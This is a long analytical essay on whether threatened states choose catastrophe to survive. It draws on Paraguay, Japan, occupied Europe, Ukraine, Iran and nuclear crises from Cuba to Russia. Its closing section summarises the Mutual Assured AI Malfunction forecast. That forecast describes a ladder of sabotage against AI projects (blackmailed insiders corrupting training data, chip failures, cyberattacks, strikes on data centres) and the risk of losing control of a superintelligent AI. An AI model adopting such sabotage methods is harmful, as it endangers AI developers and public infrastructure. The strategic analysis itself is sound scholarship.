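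After the allies invaded Paraguay in 1866, López began to seek terms, and he met Mitre that September. Mitre was willing to talk, but Pedro II, the emperor of Brazil, had already forbidden his commanders to meet López or consider any offer of peace. Weisiger argues that Argentine leaders wanted to absorb Paraguay, so they understood why López had attacked. Brazilian leaders had no such plan, took his stated fears for a pretext, and decided he was a tyrant who had to be removed.

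In 1867, a British diplomat carried proposals under which Paraguay would stay independent and López would leave for Europe, but López refused. Brazil might have refused too, so his answer may not have changed the outcome. Still, it is unusually direct evidence about his priorities, because the proposals would have preserved the state and ended his rule.

López also turned on his own elite, and in 1868 he had hundreds of suspected conspirators tortured or executed. According to *Court of Blood*, the authorities executed his brother-in-law, General Vicente Barrios, on the same day they commuted the death sentence of Barrios's wife, López's sister. Women, children and old people kept households and farms going, often under coercion, according to The Asunción Times' *New Study Shows Crushing Burden Of Paraguayan Civilians*.

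Allied troops entered the capital, Asunción, in January 1869. López retreated with an army made up mostly of boys and old men. Brazilian soldiers caught and killed him on 1 March 1870, when he is supposed to have said, "I die with my country."

#### How many people Paraguay lost

Historians still disagree about how close he came to being right. *The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone* (Whigham and Potthast, 1999) used a newly discovered census from 1870 to estimate that the population was between 420,000 and 450,000 before the war and between about 141,000 and 166,000 after it, a loss of 60% to 69%. Some of the missing people were prisoners abroad or in hiding, but disease, hunger and battle probably killed most of them. Women of roughly working age outnumbered men by four or five to one. *Country of Women?* (Alix-Garcia, Schechter and colleagues, 2022) says that the war killed up to 70% of Paraguay's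 men.

Vera Blinn Reber, who had estimated the loss at no more than about 18%, objects in *Comment on the Paraguayan Rosetta Stone* that the new figure treats the 1870 census as complete. Kleinpenning also thinks, in *Strong Reservations About "New Insights Into the Demographics of the Paraguayan War"* (2002), that officials in a shattered country missed many people. He prefers a count of 221,079 from January 1873. Whigham and Potthast concede in their reply, *Refining the Numbers* (2002), that the 1870 census may have missed children, but say that the 1873 count is known only from a German consul and a newspaper report.

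Even Kleinpenning's figure implies a loss of about half when measured against the same pre-war population. Reber's estimate therefore looks too low, unless the pre-war population was much smaller than Whigham and Potthast believe.

Paraguay is probably the best example of a state that lost a catastrophic share of its people and survived. It survived largely because its enemies disagreed, and Brazil protected it after the war against Argentina's territorial demands. Paraguayan resistance may have helped by accident. A heavy allied defeat in September 1866, together with unrest at home, led Argentina to withdraw most of its troops, which left Brazil as the main occupying power.

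### Japan in 1941 and 1945

Japan's leaders knew more about their chances in 1941 than López had known about his. The American economy was more than five times the size of Japan's, and much of the Japanese army was committed to the war in China. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku told the prime minister that the navy would do well for six months to a year, but he had no confidence in a war of two or three years. Admiral Nagano Osami, chief of the naval staff, doubted that Japan would win even if it attacked at once.

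Japan's leaders went ahead with the war mainly because of oil. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies in the summer of 1941 after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Nagano warned that stocks would last about two years, or a year and a half in a war. The United States would end the embargo only if Japan withdrew completely from China. At a meeting on 30 October, almost all the leaders agreed that accepting this condition would eventually make Japan a third-rate power. They chose to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, and hope that the United States would tire of the war and accept a compromise.

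Japan does not belong in the table for 1941, because the state was not in immediate danger. The American terms left its home islands, government and emperor alone. Japan's leaders knowingly risked the state's future to keep an empire and the rank of a great power. A defender of claim (d) could answer that they expected further American demands until nothing was left. A planning document from September 1941 did predict this, but the officials who wrote it already favoured war as a last resort.

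By the summer of 1945, American bombers had burned most of Japan's large cities, and Japanese leaders were trying to get the Soviet Union to mediate. On 6 August an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Two days later the Soviet Union declared war on Japan, and on 9 August a second bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki.

The six members of Japan's Supreme War Council met on 9 August 1945, and all of them wanted the Allies to guarantee the throne. Three, including the prime minister and the foreign minister, would have surrendered on that condition alone. The war minister, Anami Korechika, and the chiefs of the army and navy staffs also wanted Japan to disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals and avoid or limit an occupation. The council was tied, and the full cabinet could not agree either. The prime minister asked Emperor Hirohito to decide, and early on 10 August he sided with the group that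 asked only for the throne.

The United States did not give the guarantee. It replied that the emperor's authority would be subject to an Allied commander. Japan's leaders divided again, and on 14 August Hirohito ordered them to accept. That night a group of officers seized the palace grounds and searched for the recording of his surrender broadcast, but their coup failed by morning.

About three million Japanese had died in the war, roughly 4% of the population. The Japanese state had asked as much of its citizens as almost any in history, even training women and schoolchildren to fight an invasion with bamboo spears. But it accepted an occupation that lasted until 1952 and took away its control over foreign policy, which Fazal counts as the death of a state. Every member of the council insisted on keeping the throne, and three of them wanted to fight on mainly for conditions that would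 have protected the army as well. One man broke the tie, and if the decision had been Anami's, Japan would probably have fought on, so it is hard to say what the state itself wanted.

### States that yielded

Czechoslovakia's case is almost the reverse of what the organism argument predicts. In September 1938, when Hitler demanded its German-speaking border regions, crowds in Prague called for resistance and the government mobilised over a million men. Britain and France agreed to Hitler's demand at Munich, and President Edvard Beneš gave in, against the advice of several generals, because he believed a war without allies would end in a massacre. Over the following weeks, the country lost its border fortifications and about a third of its population to Germany, Hungary and Poland.

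In March 1939, Hitler summoned Beneš's successor, Emil Hácha, to Berlin, where Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha signed away what was left of his country. Prague came through the war mostly undamaged, and Czechoslovakia was restored in 1945. But the Nazis murdered about 78,000 of the roughly 118,000 Jews in the Czech lands, so surrender protected some citizens much more than others. Poland fought and lost a far larger share of its people, although the comparison exaggerates the benefit of surrender because the Nazis planned to treat Poles more brutally from the start.

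Under German occupation, Denmark kept its king, parliament, courts and police, and held a parliamentary election in 1943. That August, its government resigned rather than introduce the death penalty for sabotage. When the Germans tried to arrest Denmark's Jews in October, more than 7,000 people escaped to Sweden by boat. Danish leaders had expected a fairly mild occupation, which made yielding easier. Germany invaded Norway on the same day as Denmark, and Norway's leaders could expect much the same treatment, but they fought for two months and then continued the war from London. Norway's mountains, its distance from Germany and British help explain part of the difference. The king's refusal to appoint a pro-German prime minister probably explains some of it too.

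France was a great power, and its leaders disagreed openly. In June 1940, Paul Reynaud, the prime minister, wanted the army in France to lay down its arms while the government carried on the war from North Africa. General Maxime Weygand opposed this because he would not let the army take the blame and feared disorder at home. Reynaud resigned, and Marshal Philippe Pétain asked for an armistice the next day. The terms left France a government, an unoccupied zone in the south, its colonies and a disarmed fleet.

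Pétain's supporters also gained from the defeat. On 10 July, parliament voted by 569 to 80 to give him full powers, which ended the Third Republic. His regime's police then helped to deport about 76,000 Jews, most of whom the Nazis murdered. So leaders can yield, as well as fight, for their own benefit. From London, Charles de Gaulle claimed to represent the real France. Anyone who says the French state chose to yield has to explain why Pétain's cabinet counts as the state and de Gaulle's movement does not.

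### Ukraine and Iran

In February 2022, Volodymyr Zelensky turned down an American offer to evacuate him from Kyiv. He could have saved himself by leaving, so his decision meets half of the test for claim (d). It does not meet the other half, because most Ukrainians also wanted to fight.

By 2025 most Ukrainians wanted to negotiate, and government policy moved in the same direction. In March 2025, the government accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, which Russia did not accept. In December, Zelensky offered to give up Ukraine's bid to join NATO in return for Western security guarantees. He still refused to hand over the part of the Donetsk region that Ukraine held, but polls found that most Ukrainians also opposed handing it over. A state that put its own survival above its citizens' wishes would probably have resisted a ceasefire that let Russia regroup.

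The way Ukraine has spread the burden of fighting also fits poorly with the comparison to a body that sacrifices its cells. In 2024, it lowered the age of conscription from 27 to 25, but resisted American pressure to lower it to 18 even though it was short of infantry. Ukraine's generation of men in their early twenties is unusually small, and officials worried about its future. In August 2025, the government let men aged 18 to 22 travel abroad. Conscripts have also resisted serving, and by late 2025 prosecutors had opened well over 200,000 cases of desertion or absence without leave.

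Iran's rulers have been more explicit about ranking the whole above the parts. In January 1988, during the war with Iraq, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini ruled that preserving the Islamic government came before religious duties such as prayer and fasting. Six months later, he accepted a ceasefire, which he compared to drinking poison. He had insisted for years on removing Saddam Hussein, but by then the war was endangering the regime. As one would expect, putting the regime's survival first led him to stop fighting.

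His successor, Ali Khamenei, behaved similarly in June 2025. After American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Iran gave advance warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and accepted a ceasefire the next day. Donald Trump had demanded "unconditional surrender" a week earlier but settled for much less.

The war that began in February 2026 was more dangerous, since it killed Khamenei on the first day. Iranian leaders answered with missiles and pressure on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, but they also signed the June memorandum and sent Washington a peace plan in September. Continuing to fight two nuclear powers was a risk, but Iran's rulers kept looking for terms that would leave them in power, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had preferred the country's destruction to compromise.

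GAMAAN's June survey suggests that many Iranians did not share their rulers' aims, so Iran meets the half of the test that Ukraine fails. It fails the other half because its officials had good reason to think they would be killed if they lost power. An enemy had killed their leader, and their security forces had killed protesters in January.

### Error and accepted risk

Mann (2023), in *Wars, Rulers, Rationality*, surveys wars from ancient Rome and imperial China to the present. He concludes that a handful of rulers and advisers nearly always made the decision to go to war, under both autocratic and representative governments. He also concludes that most wars were irrational in their means or their ends, except when strong powers attacked weak ones or when states defended themselves with a reasonable chance of success.

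His evidence includes several counts of how often the side that started a war won it. In one, initiators won 34 of 49 wars between 1816 and 1965, but 17 of those victories were by major powers over minor ones. When major powers fought each other, the initiator won three times and lost five. In a count of twentieth-century wars, initiators lost 20, won 5 and drew 5. In Latin America after independence, initiators lost six wars and won two, and all eight rulers who started them lost office.

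These figures are weaker evidence of error than they look. When a war has a winner, usually half the participants lose, and fighting at even odds can be sensible if the alternative looks worse, as it did to Japan's leaders in 1941. We cannot tell from a record of defeats whether leaders misjudged the odds or knew them and accepted them.

In *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) studied all significant uses of force between states since 1945 and found miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. Leaders often had the information they needed but ignored it because they wanted to believe that force would work. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is one of his examples. Mann, writing in New Left Review, attributes Vladimir Putin's confidence partly to Russia's earlier successes against much weaker forces and partly to contempt for Ukrainians.

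Lebow's figure may be too high, because a failed plan tends to look like a miscalculation in hindsight. He acknowledges that misjudgement can also prevent wars, for instance when a government overestimates its enemy. A study of cases in which states used force cannot show how often that happens. Even if the true share is closer to half, many initiators did not expect a catastrophe, and so were not accepting one.

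This seems to conflict with Weisiger, who finds that wars of optimism are usually limited. Both findings can be true if error explains the start of a war better than its continuation. López entered his war expecting Urquiza's help, but no reasonable person could still have expected victory in 1868. Leaders who ignore bad news can prolong an error for months, perhaps for a year or two, but error doesn't explain well why a war continues after the enemy has taken the capital.

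The surviving part of claim (d) therefore concerns leaders who knew they were losing and continued anyway. In the clearest cases, either the enemy refused to negotiate or the leader had no personal future after a defeat, and often both. Hitler in 1945 is the extreme example. About half of the German soldiers who died in the war died after July 1944. In March 1945, he ordered the destruction of Germany's own bridges, railways and factories, and told his armaments minister, Albert Speer, that the nation had proved the weaker. Speer and many local officials ignored or obstructed the order. If the German state had a drive to preserve itself, Hitler was by then acting against it.

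Governments therefore rarely, if ever, choose catastrophe deliberately for the state's own sake, and none of the cases in the table is a clear example. But a frightened government that misjudges its enemy can start a catastrophic war without making that choice. To forecast whether a threatened state will start such a war, an observer should find out whether officials who bring its leaders bad news keep their jobs. Once a war has begun, the terms on offer matter more, especially whether they leave the leaders a way to survive.

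## Checking the claim against nuclear crises

The Paraguayan state survived its catastrophic war, but a government at war with a nuclear power may not. Japan's leaders saw their losses mount for years before asking for terms in 1945, whereas a large nuclear exchange could kill most people in a country's main cities within hours. The Loop's *Nuclear deterrence or nuclear collapse?* adds that, according to several models, a major nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the planet, would cause a famine that kills billions.

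Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of claim (d), that a state will accept catastrophic risk to preserve itself. Using them to defend the state can destroy the people it exists to protect, and probably the state too. But even a state that would never fight a nuclear war could gain a lot by making its rivals think it would.

### What governments say they would defend

Most nuclear-armed governments publish a doctrine, a statement of what their weapons are for and when they might use them. *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age* (Considine, 2025) collects the phrases five of them use. The table adds North Korea's 2022 law and each government's position on using nuclear weapons first.

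| State | What the weapons protect, in its own account | Would it use them first? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Vital interests | It does not rule this out |
| France | Vital interests | It does not rule this out |
| United Kingdom | Its way of life | It does not rule this out |
| China | National strategic security | It promises not to |
| Russia | Sovereignty and territorial integrity | Yes, under some conditions |
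| North Korea | The state, its leadership and its nuclear command | Yes, under some conditions |

Most of these phrases are deliberately vague, because a rival who knew the exact limit could safely go right up to it.

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's latest nuclear deterrence policy, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), on 19 November 2024. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's official translation, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear, chemical or biological attack on itself or its allies, or a conventional attack on Russia or Belarus that creates "a critical threat to their sovereignty and (or) territorial integrity". The president decides whether to use them.

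Under the 2020 version, Russia could answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons only if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state" (Arms Control Association, *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*). The new condition is easier to meet, because a state can lose a province and survive, as Finland did in 1944. It is also closer to Kjellén's idea that a state minds losing land more than losing people. But the older wording still appears in Russia's general military doctrine of 2014, which Podvig (2026) treats as current in *The limits of nuclear threats*. Russian officials can therefore cite whichever version suits them.

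North Korea's law comes closest to protecting a single person. It calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of the nuclear forces, which Kim Jong Un holds. Such a strike would not help a population facing American retaliation, but the threat of it gives an enemy a strong reason not to try to kill Kim.

### Whether survival can be the goal

In 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges gave a non-binding opinion on 8 July 1996. According to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), they found that using the weapons would generally break the law of war, but could not decide whether this held in extreme self-defence, when "the very survival of a State" was at stake. They split seven to seven on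 these findings, and the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, settled the matter with his casting vote.

The tie does not mean that half the judges thought a state's survival could justify nuclear war, because judges who voted the same way disagreed about this. Three of the seven who voted against the paragraph believed the law already banned nuclear weapons completely. Gilbert Guillaume, who also voted against it, believed nearly the reverse, that the law cannot take away a state's last means of ensuring its survival. Bedjaoui voted for the paragraph but thought it would be very rash to rank a state's survival above humanity's. Carl-August Fleischhauer also voted for it, and would have allowed nuclear weapons as a last resort under narrow conditions. Claim (c), that the whole ranks above its parts, therefore divided even the judges who voted for the paragraph.

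Considine uses the opinion to argue that survival has become a goal that can justify anything, including nuclear war. Before the 1950s, a government could hope to protect its people by defeating the enemy. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other with hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles, neither could protect its own citizens, so each relied for its survival on threatening a war that might destroy it.

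Considine concludes that nobody can take survival for granted as a goal, because strategists have never agreed on what it would mean after a nuclear war. Herman Kahn thought it meant keeping something like an American or Russian standard of living. Glenn Snyder thought the winner would be the side whose power had improved most compared with its opponent's. A ruined country could win by Snyder's measure but not survive by Kahn's. Bernard Brodie expected total nuclear war to destroy even the values, such as personal freedom, that might make it worth fighting. Considine also asks whose survival counts, since governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, which have already harmed the people living near the test sites.

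Retaliation illustrates the problem. Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, with orders in case an attack destroys the government. Firing the missiles at that point could not save the state. An agent that cared only about its own survival would have no reason to fire them, but it would have a strong reason to convince its enemies that it would.

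Considine's argument is strong against theories that predict a state's behaviour from its wish to survive, because a government can cite survival as a reason either to build more weapons or to give them up. It is weaker as an account of how leaders think in a crisis, because Kennedy and Khrushchev did not need to agree on a definition of survival in 1962 to know that they wanted to avoid nuclear war.

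### Raising the risk without choosing war

A threat to start a war that would destroy one's own country is hard to believe. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling described a kind of threat that can still work, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government takes steps that might lead to war by accident, such as a blockade or a military alert. Both sides then share the danger, and each hopes the other will back down first. Schelling later compared this to two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither would jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge.

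Suppose two states, A and B, are in a crisis that escalates in rounds. Each values winning the dispute at 0 and nuclear war at -100. Yielding is worth -9 to A, which cares more about the dispute, and -5 to B. If B were sure that one more round would make A yield, it would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 5% in that round, because a 5% chance of losing 100 is as bad as a certain loss of 5. A would accept up to 9% if it were sure that B would yield.

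| Round | Risk of war in this round | Total risk so far | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.0% | Continues | Continues |
| 2 | 4% | 5.9% | Continues | Continues |
| 3 | 6% | 11.6% | Would continue | Yields first |
| 4 | 8% | 18.6% | Would continue | |
| 5 | 10% | 26.8% | Would yield first | |

B gives in after two rounds, by which time the two states have run a 5.9% risk of nuclear war. That is more than B would have accepted at the start, even to win. If B had cared as much as A, they would have gone through four rounds and run a risk of nearly 19%. They would have reached that figure without either state choosing it, because each would have repeatedly judged that one more round was worth it.

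These limits apply only if each state is confident of winning the next round. If B thought there was only an even chance that A would give in, B would accept a risk of at most about 2.6% and would stop after the first round. Overconfidence therefore makes a crisis more dangerous even when nobody wants war.

If B counts its citizens at a fifth of their worth, like the organism-like state in the calculation of the cost threshold for war, it scores nuclear war at only -20. Its limit then rises from 5% to 25%, and it easily outlasts A. A government can therefore gain by seeming not to care about its people, even if it does, so a leader's remarks about accepting mass death are poor evidence for the organism view.

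### What leaders said and planned in the 1950s

Mao Zedong made the most famous remark of this kind. In Moscow in November 1957, he told the leaders of other communist parties that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or even half, but that the survivors would live under socialism and the population would recover within some years. He was treating people as replaceable, like a body's skin cells. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that Antonín Novotný, the Czechoslovak leader, was horrified, because his country had only about 12 million people and would have lost them all.

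Mao had reasons to talk this way. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, so sounding unafraid was one of the few answers he had to American threats, and he wanted the Soviet Union to take more risks. He acted more carefully than he talked. In 1958, he had his army shell islands held by Chiang Kai-shek's forces near the Chinese coast, but told it not to fire on the American ships escorting supplies there. In 1969, after border clashes with China, Soviet officials hinted at a strike on its nuclear sites. China agreed to talks, and its leaders left Beijing that October in case the talks were cover for an attack.

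West Germany's government faced a more direct estimate of its people's losses. In June 1955, a month after the country joined NATO, the alliance's air forces simulated 335 nuclear strikes in a few days, most of them on German soil, in an exercise called Carte Blanche. An estimated 1.7 million people in West Germany would have died and 3.5 million would have been wounded, not counting casualties from radioactive fallout. NATO's plan for defending the country would therefore have killed or wounded about one in ten of its roughly 50 million people.

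The figures caused an outcry, but Chancellor Konrad Adenauer kept West Germany in NATO and won an absolute majority in the 1957 election. Adenauer and his voters probably thought that the weapons made such a war very unlikely, and preferred a small risk of it to a larger risk of Soviet domination. This seems a more likely explanation than the state putting its independence above its people's lives. Adenauer and his voters also had little control over the outcome, because only the American president could decide to use the weapons.

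### Cuba, October 1962

The Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion. American aircraft photographed them in mid-October. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and prepared for an air strike and an invasion.

On 26 October, Castro wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an attack within one to three days, more likely an air strike than an invasion. If the Americans did invade, he advised, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever" (JFK Library translation). He also assured Khrushchev that Cuban morale was extremely high (in the version in *Khrushchev Castro Letters Cuban Missile Crisis*, 2015), but nobody had asked Cubans whether they would accept a nuclear war.

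Khrushchev refused, replying on 30 October that such a strike would have started a thermonuclear world war and that Cuba would have burned first. Castro answered that he had meant a response to an invasion, not an unprovoked attack, and that he had known Cuba would be annihilated. The letters became public in 1990, when UPI (1990) reported that Castro had urged Khrushchev to use the atom bomb and been rebuffed.

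Khrushchev had settled with Kennedy by then. Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010) describes Kennedy's offer on 27 October to end the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. That evening his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October and, in *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro*, written the same day, presented the promise not to invade as the main gain.

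| Leader | Gave up | Got |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | The option of invading Cuba, and the missiles in Turkey | The removal of the Soviet missiles |
| Khrushchev | The missiles in Cuba, in public and under pressure | The promise about Cuba and the secret one about Turkey |
| Castro | Weapons he had agreed to host, without anyone consulting him | An American promise he did not trust |

Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen wrote that the president later put the odds of the Soviets going to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, believed the risk had been small. Kennedy's figure is a recollection, and he may have overstated it. But if he believed anything like it at the time, he accepted an enormous risk over weapons that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought made little difference to the military balance. He was also looking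 for a way out. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a plan for the United Nations to propose a public exchange of the missiles in Cuba and Turkey if Khrushchev refused the private offer.

McNamara said that when he met Castro in 1992, Castro told him he had recommended using nuclear weapons during the Cuban missile crisis, knowing that Cuba would be destroyed. This is the best evidence in any of these crises that a leader might choose to lose his whole people. But it supports claim (d) less than it first appears to, because Castro would probably have lost his power, and perhaps his life, in an invasion. He also did not control the weapons. The Soviet Union had sent about a hundred shorter-range nuclear warheads to Cuba as well, and on 27 October Moscow forbade its commander there to use any without permission.

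### Russian threats over Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later, he ordered his nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, writes that foreign governments condemned this almost at once. Russian officials then retreated to their doctrine, which at that time allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the state's existence was in danger. Podvig argues that Russia could not credibly claim this about a war it had started and could stop by withdrawing.

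The most dangerous moment probably came that autumn. At the end of September, with its army in retreat, Russia announced that it was annexing four Ukrainian regions and promised to protect them by all available means. Bob Woodward reported in *War* (2024) that American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 50%. In November, Russian troops abandoned the city of Kherson, the capital of one of those regions. Putin had called it Russian for ever six weeks earlier, but he did not use a nuclear weapon to keep it.

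Later events also tested the doctrine. Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held part of it for months. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hidden in lorries damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The 2024 text's conditions for nuclear use include an attack on infrastructure that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, and an official could have argued that the drone attack met this condition. Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. Putin had said in May 2025 that there had been no need for nuclear weapons and that he hoped there would not be.

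Putin has continued to make nuclear threats. On 1 October 2026, he said that if anyone attacked Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, the question of using every weapon Russia had would "inevitably and immediately be on the agenda", according to The Straits Times' *World living through a dangerous moment, says Putin* (2026). He was promising only to consider nuclear use, which commits him to very little. In the same speech he warned that escalation could quickly and unexpectedly reach a point of no return, which is close to Schelling's account of how such threats work. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) argues that he does not want a nuclear war and raises the threat to coerce others.

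On 19 November 2026, Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought, but they set no date for talks on nuclear risks and did not mention Ukraine (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Four days later, Sanders (2026), in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, reported on an article by Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, who wrote that NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike. If he is right, Russia's conditions for a nuclear strike have been met at least once, and Putin still decided against one. An observer can therefore use the conditions to predict when Russian officials will claim a right to strike, but not to predict that Russia will strike.

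Podvig concludes that nuclear weapons have proved essentially unusable and have not been an effective means of coercion. The second claim seems too strong. Russia's threats did not stop Western governments from arming Ukraine, but fear of escalation slowed them. The United States did not let Ukraine fire its longer-range missiles into Russia until November 2024, more than two and a half years into the war.

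### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May it struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it said militants used. Over the next four days, the two countries attacked each other with aircraft, drones and missiles, and dozens of people died. A ceasefire began on 10 May. Trump has repeatedly said that he prevented a nuclear war, while India says that the two armies agreed the ceasefire directly.

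India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but Pakistan has made no such promise. Around 2001, General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, told Italian researchers that Pakistan might use the weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. Nothing close to this happened when the two countries fought in 2025. Neither state was in danger, so the fighting is weak evidence of what either government would do if it were.

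The conflict between India and Pakistan shows how Schelling's shared risk can grow. On 10 May, India hit an air base near Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Indian officers may have seen the base as an ordinary military target, while Pakistani officers had to consider whether India was trying to disable the nuclear command. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the weapons, and the defence minister then denied that it had met. Leaders on both sides had to guess within hours what these moves meant.

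### Restraint or luck

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. One explanation is that leaders have been careful. Podvig's account supports this, because even China and India, which criticised Russia less than the West did, spoke against nuclear use in 2022. Some scholars describe a nuclear taboo, a widespread feeling that using the weapons at all would be wrong. The feeling cannot be universal, since many Americans in survey experiments said they would support a nuclear strike on an Iranian city, though they did not have to order one.

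The other explanation is luck, which McNamara came to believe had prevented nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without orders from Moscow and killed its pilot. On the same day, an American destroyer dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine's captain did not know whether war had begun and reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, but a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm.

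The absence of nuclear war so far cannot settle the argument. Suppose the chance of nuclear war has been the same every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If it was 0.1% a year, the world had about a 93% chance of avoiding war for the 77 years to 2026. If it was 1%, the chance was still about 46%, so avoiding war would not be very surprising at either rate. Over the next century, however, the risk of war would be about 10% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher one. An annual risk of 4% looks unlikely, because the world would have had only about a 4% chance of avoiding war for so long.

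The two explanations can also both be true. Restraint explains why Khrushchev, Kennedy and Putin looked for ways to avoid using the weapons, and luck explains why nobody below them used one first. Leaders control their own decisions much better than those of their subordinates. A government that raises an alert is trusting its own officers, and the enemy's, to be as cautious as Arkhipov and Petrov were.

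### Nuclear states in real danger

Most nuclear crises are a weak test of claim (d), because the states with the weapons were not about to disappear. One of the few that came closer began in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel, which was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, feared that the country might be destroyed. According to Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to another minister, Dayan proposed preparing for a nuclear demonstration, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. Israel recovered with conventional forces, so Meir never had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons with the country about to be destroyed.

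South Africa's white-minority government built six nuclear bombs. It dismantled them around 1990, probably partly to keep them from its successors, and gave up power after the 1994 election. No Soviet leader threatened to use the country's tens of thousands of warheads to stop it breaking up in 1991. Both governments faced internal opponents, against whom nuclear weapons would have been nearly useless, so these cases are weak evidence of how a state would respond to conquest.

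Leaders have accepted sizeable risks of catastrophe, but none has knowingly chosen certain catastrophe. Kennedy continued the blockade although he apparently thought war quite likely, and Khrushchev had already taken a similar risk by sending the missiles. Neither was defending his state's existence at the time. Schelling's model explains this better than the organism view, because in his model a state can risk catastrophe over something much less important than its survival, and will stop when the next step looks too dangerous.

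Castro is the possible exception. He was ready to recommend a war that he believed would annihilate Cuba, and it was prevented because Khrushchev controlled the weapons and had less to lose by giving in. North Korea's ruler now has both a vulnerable regime and his own nuclear weapons. Nobody knows what he would do if an invasion were about to end his rule, and the events of 1962 are no reason to assume he would act like Khrushchev.

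## Judging predictions about a race for superintelligent AI

The argument that a threatened state will risk catastrophe now appears in forecasts about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. Several analysts predict that if one country came close to building it, a rival would attack the project, or even risk nuclear war, rather than accept permanent inferiority. No government has faced that choice, so no past case can test the forecast. But an observer can still separate the predicted steps that require a state to behave like an organism from those any frightened government might take.

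### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the best-known version of the forecast in 2025, calling it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a rival's project threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. A country that controlled a superintelligent AI might use it to find enemy nuclear submarines or build a missile defence that stopped every warhead, and could then dictate terms. A country that lost control of one might kill everyone. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would have little reason to begin.

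The sabotage would follow a ladder:

- spying on AI companies' staff and internal messages
- covert sabotage, for example by blackmailed insiders who corrupt the training data or hackers who make chips fail
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- missile strikes on data centres
- attacks or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. Training a large AI model often goes wrong anyway, so sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary fault. Burying data centres would take three to five times as long as building normal ones, and rivals could sabotage the construction. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that governments explain their escalation ladders to each other, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections.

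The states in this account are "seeking to secure their own survival", and deterrence holds only while dangerous AI stays with "rational actors". But Hendrycks and colleagues also predict that officials in a close race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of their own AI rather than fall behind, which they compare to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The same government would then sabotage a rival's project partly because it might kill everyone, while running a similar risk at home. That makes most sense if the decision-maker regards defeat as about as bad as extinction. A state would have this attitude if, as claim (c) holds, it ranks the whole above the parts, because a state ends when a rival absorbs it, even though its citizens usually live on.

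There is at least one precedent for more caution. In 1942, American scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but some of them also worried that such a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of this at three in a million. He said in 1959 that it would have been better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

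### Three premises

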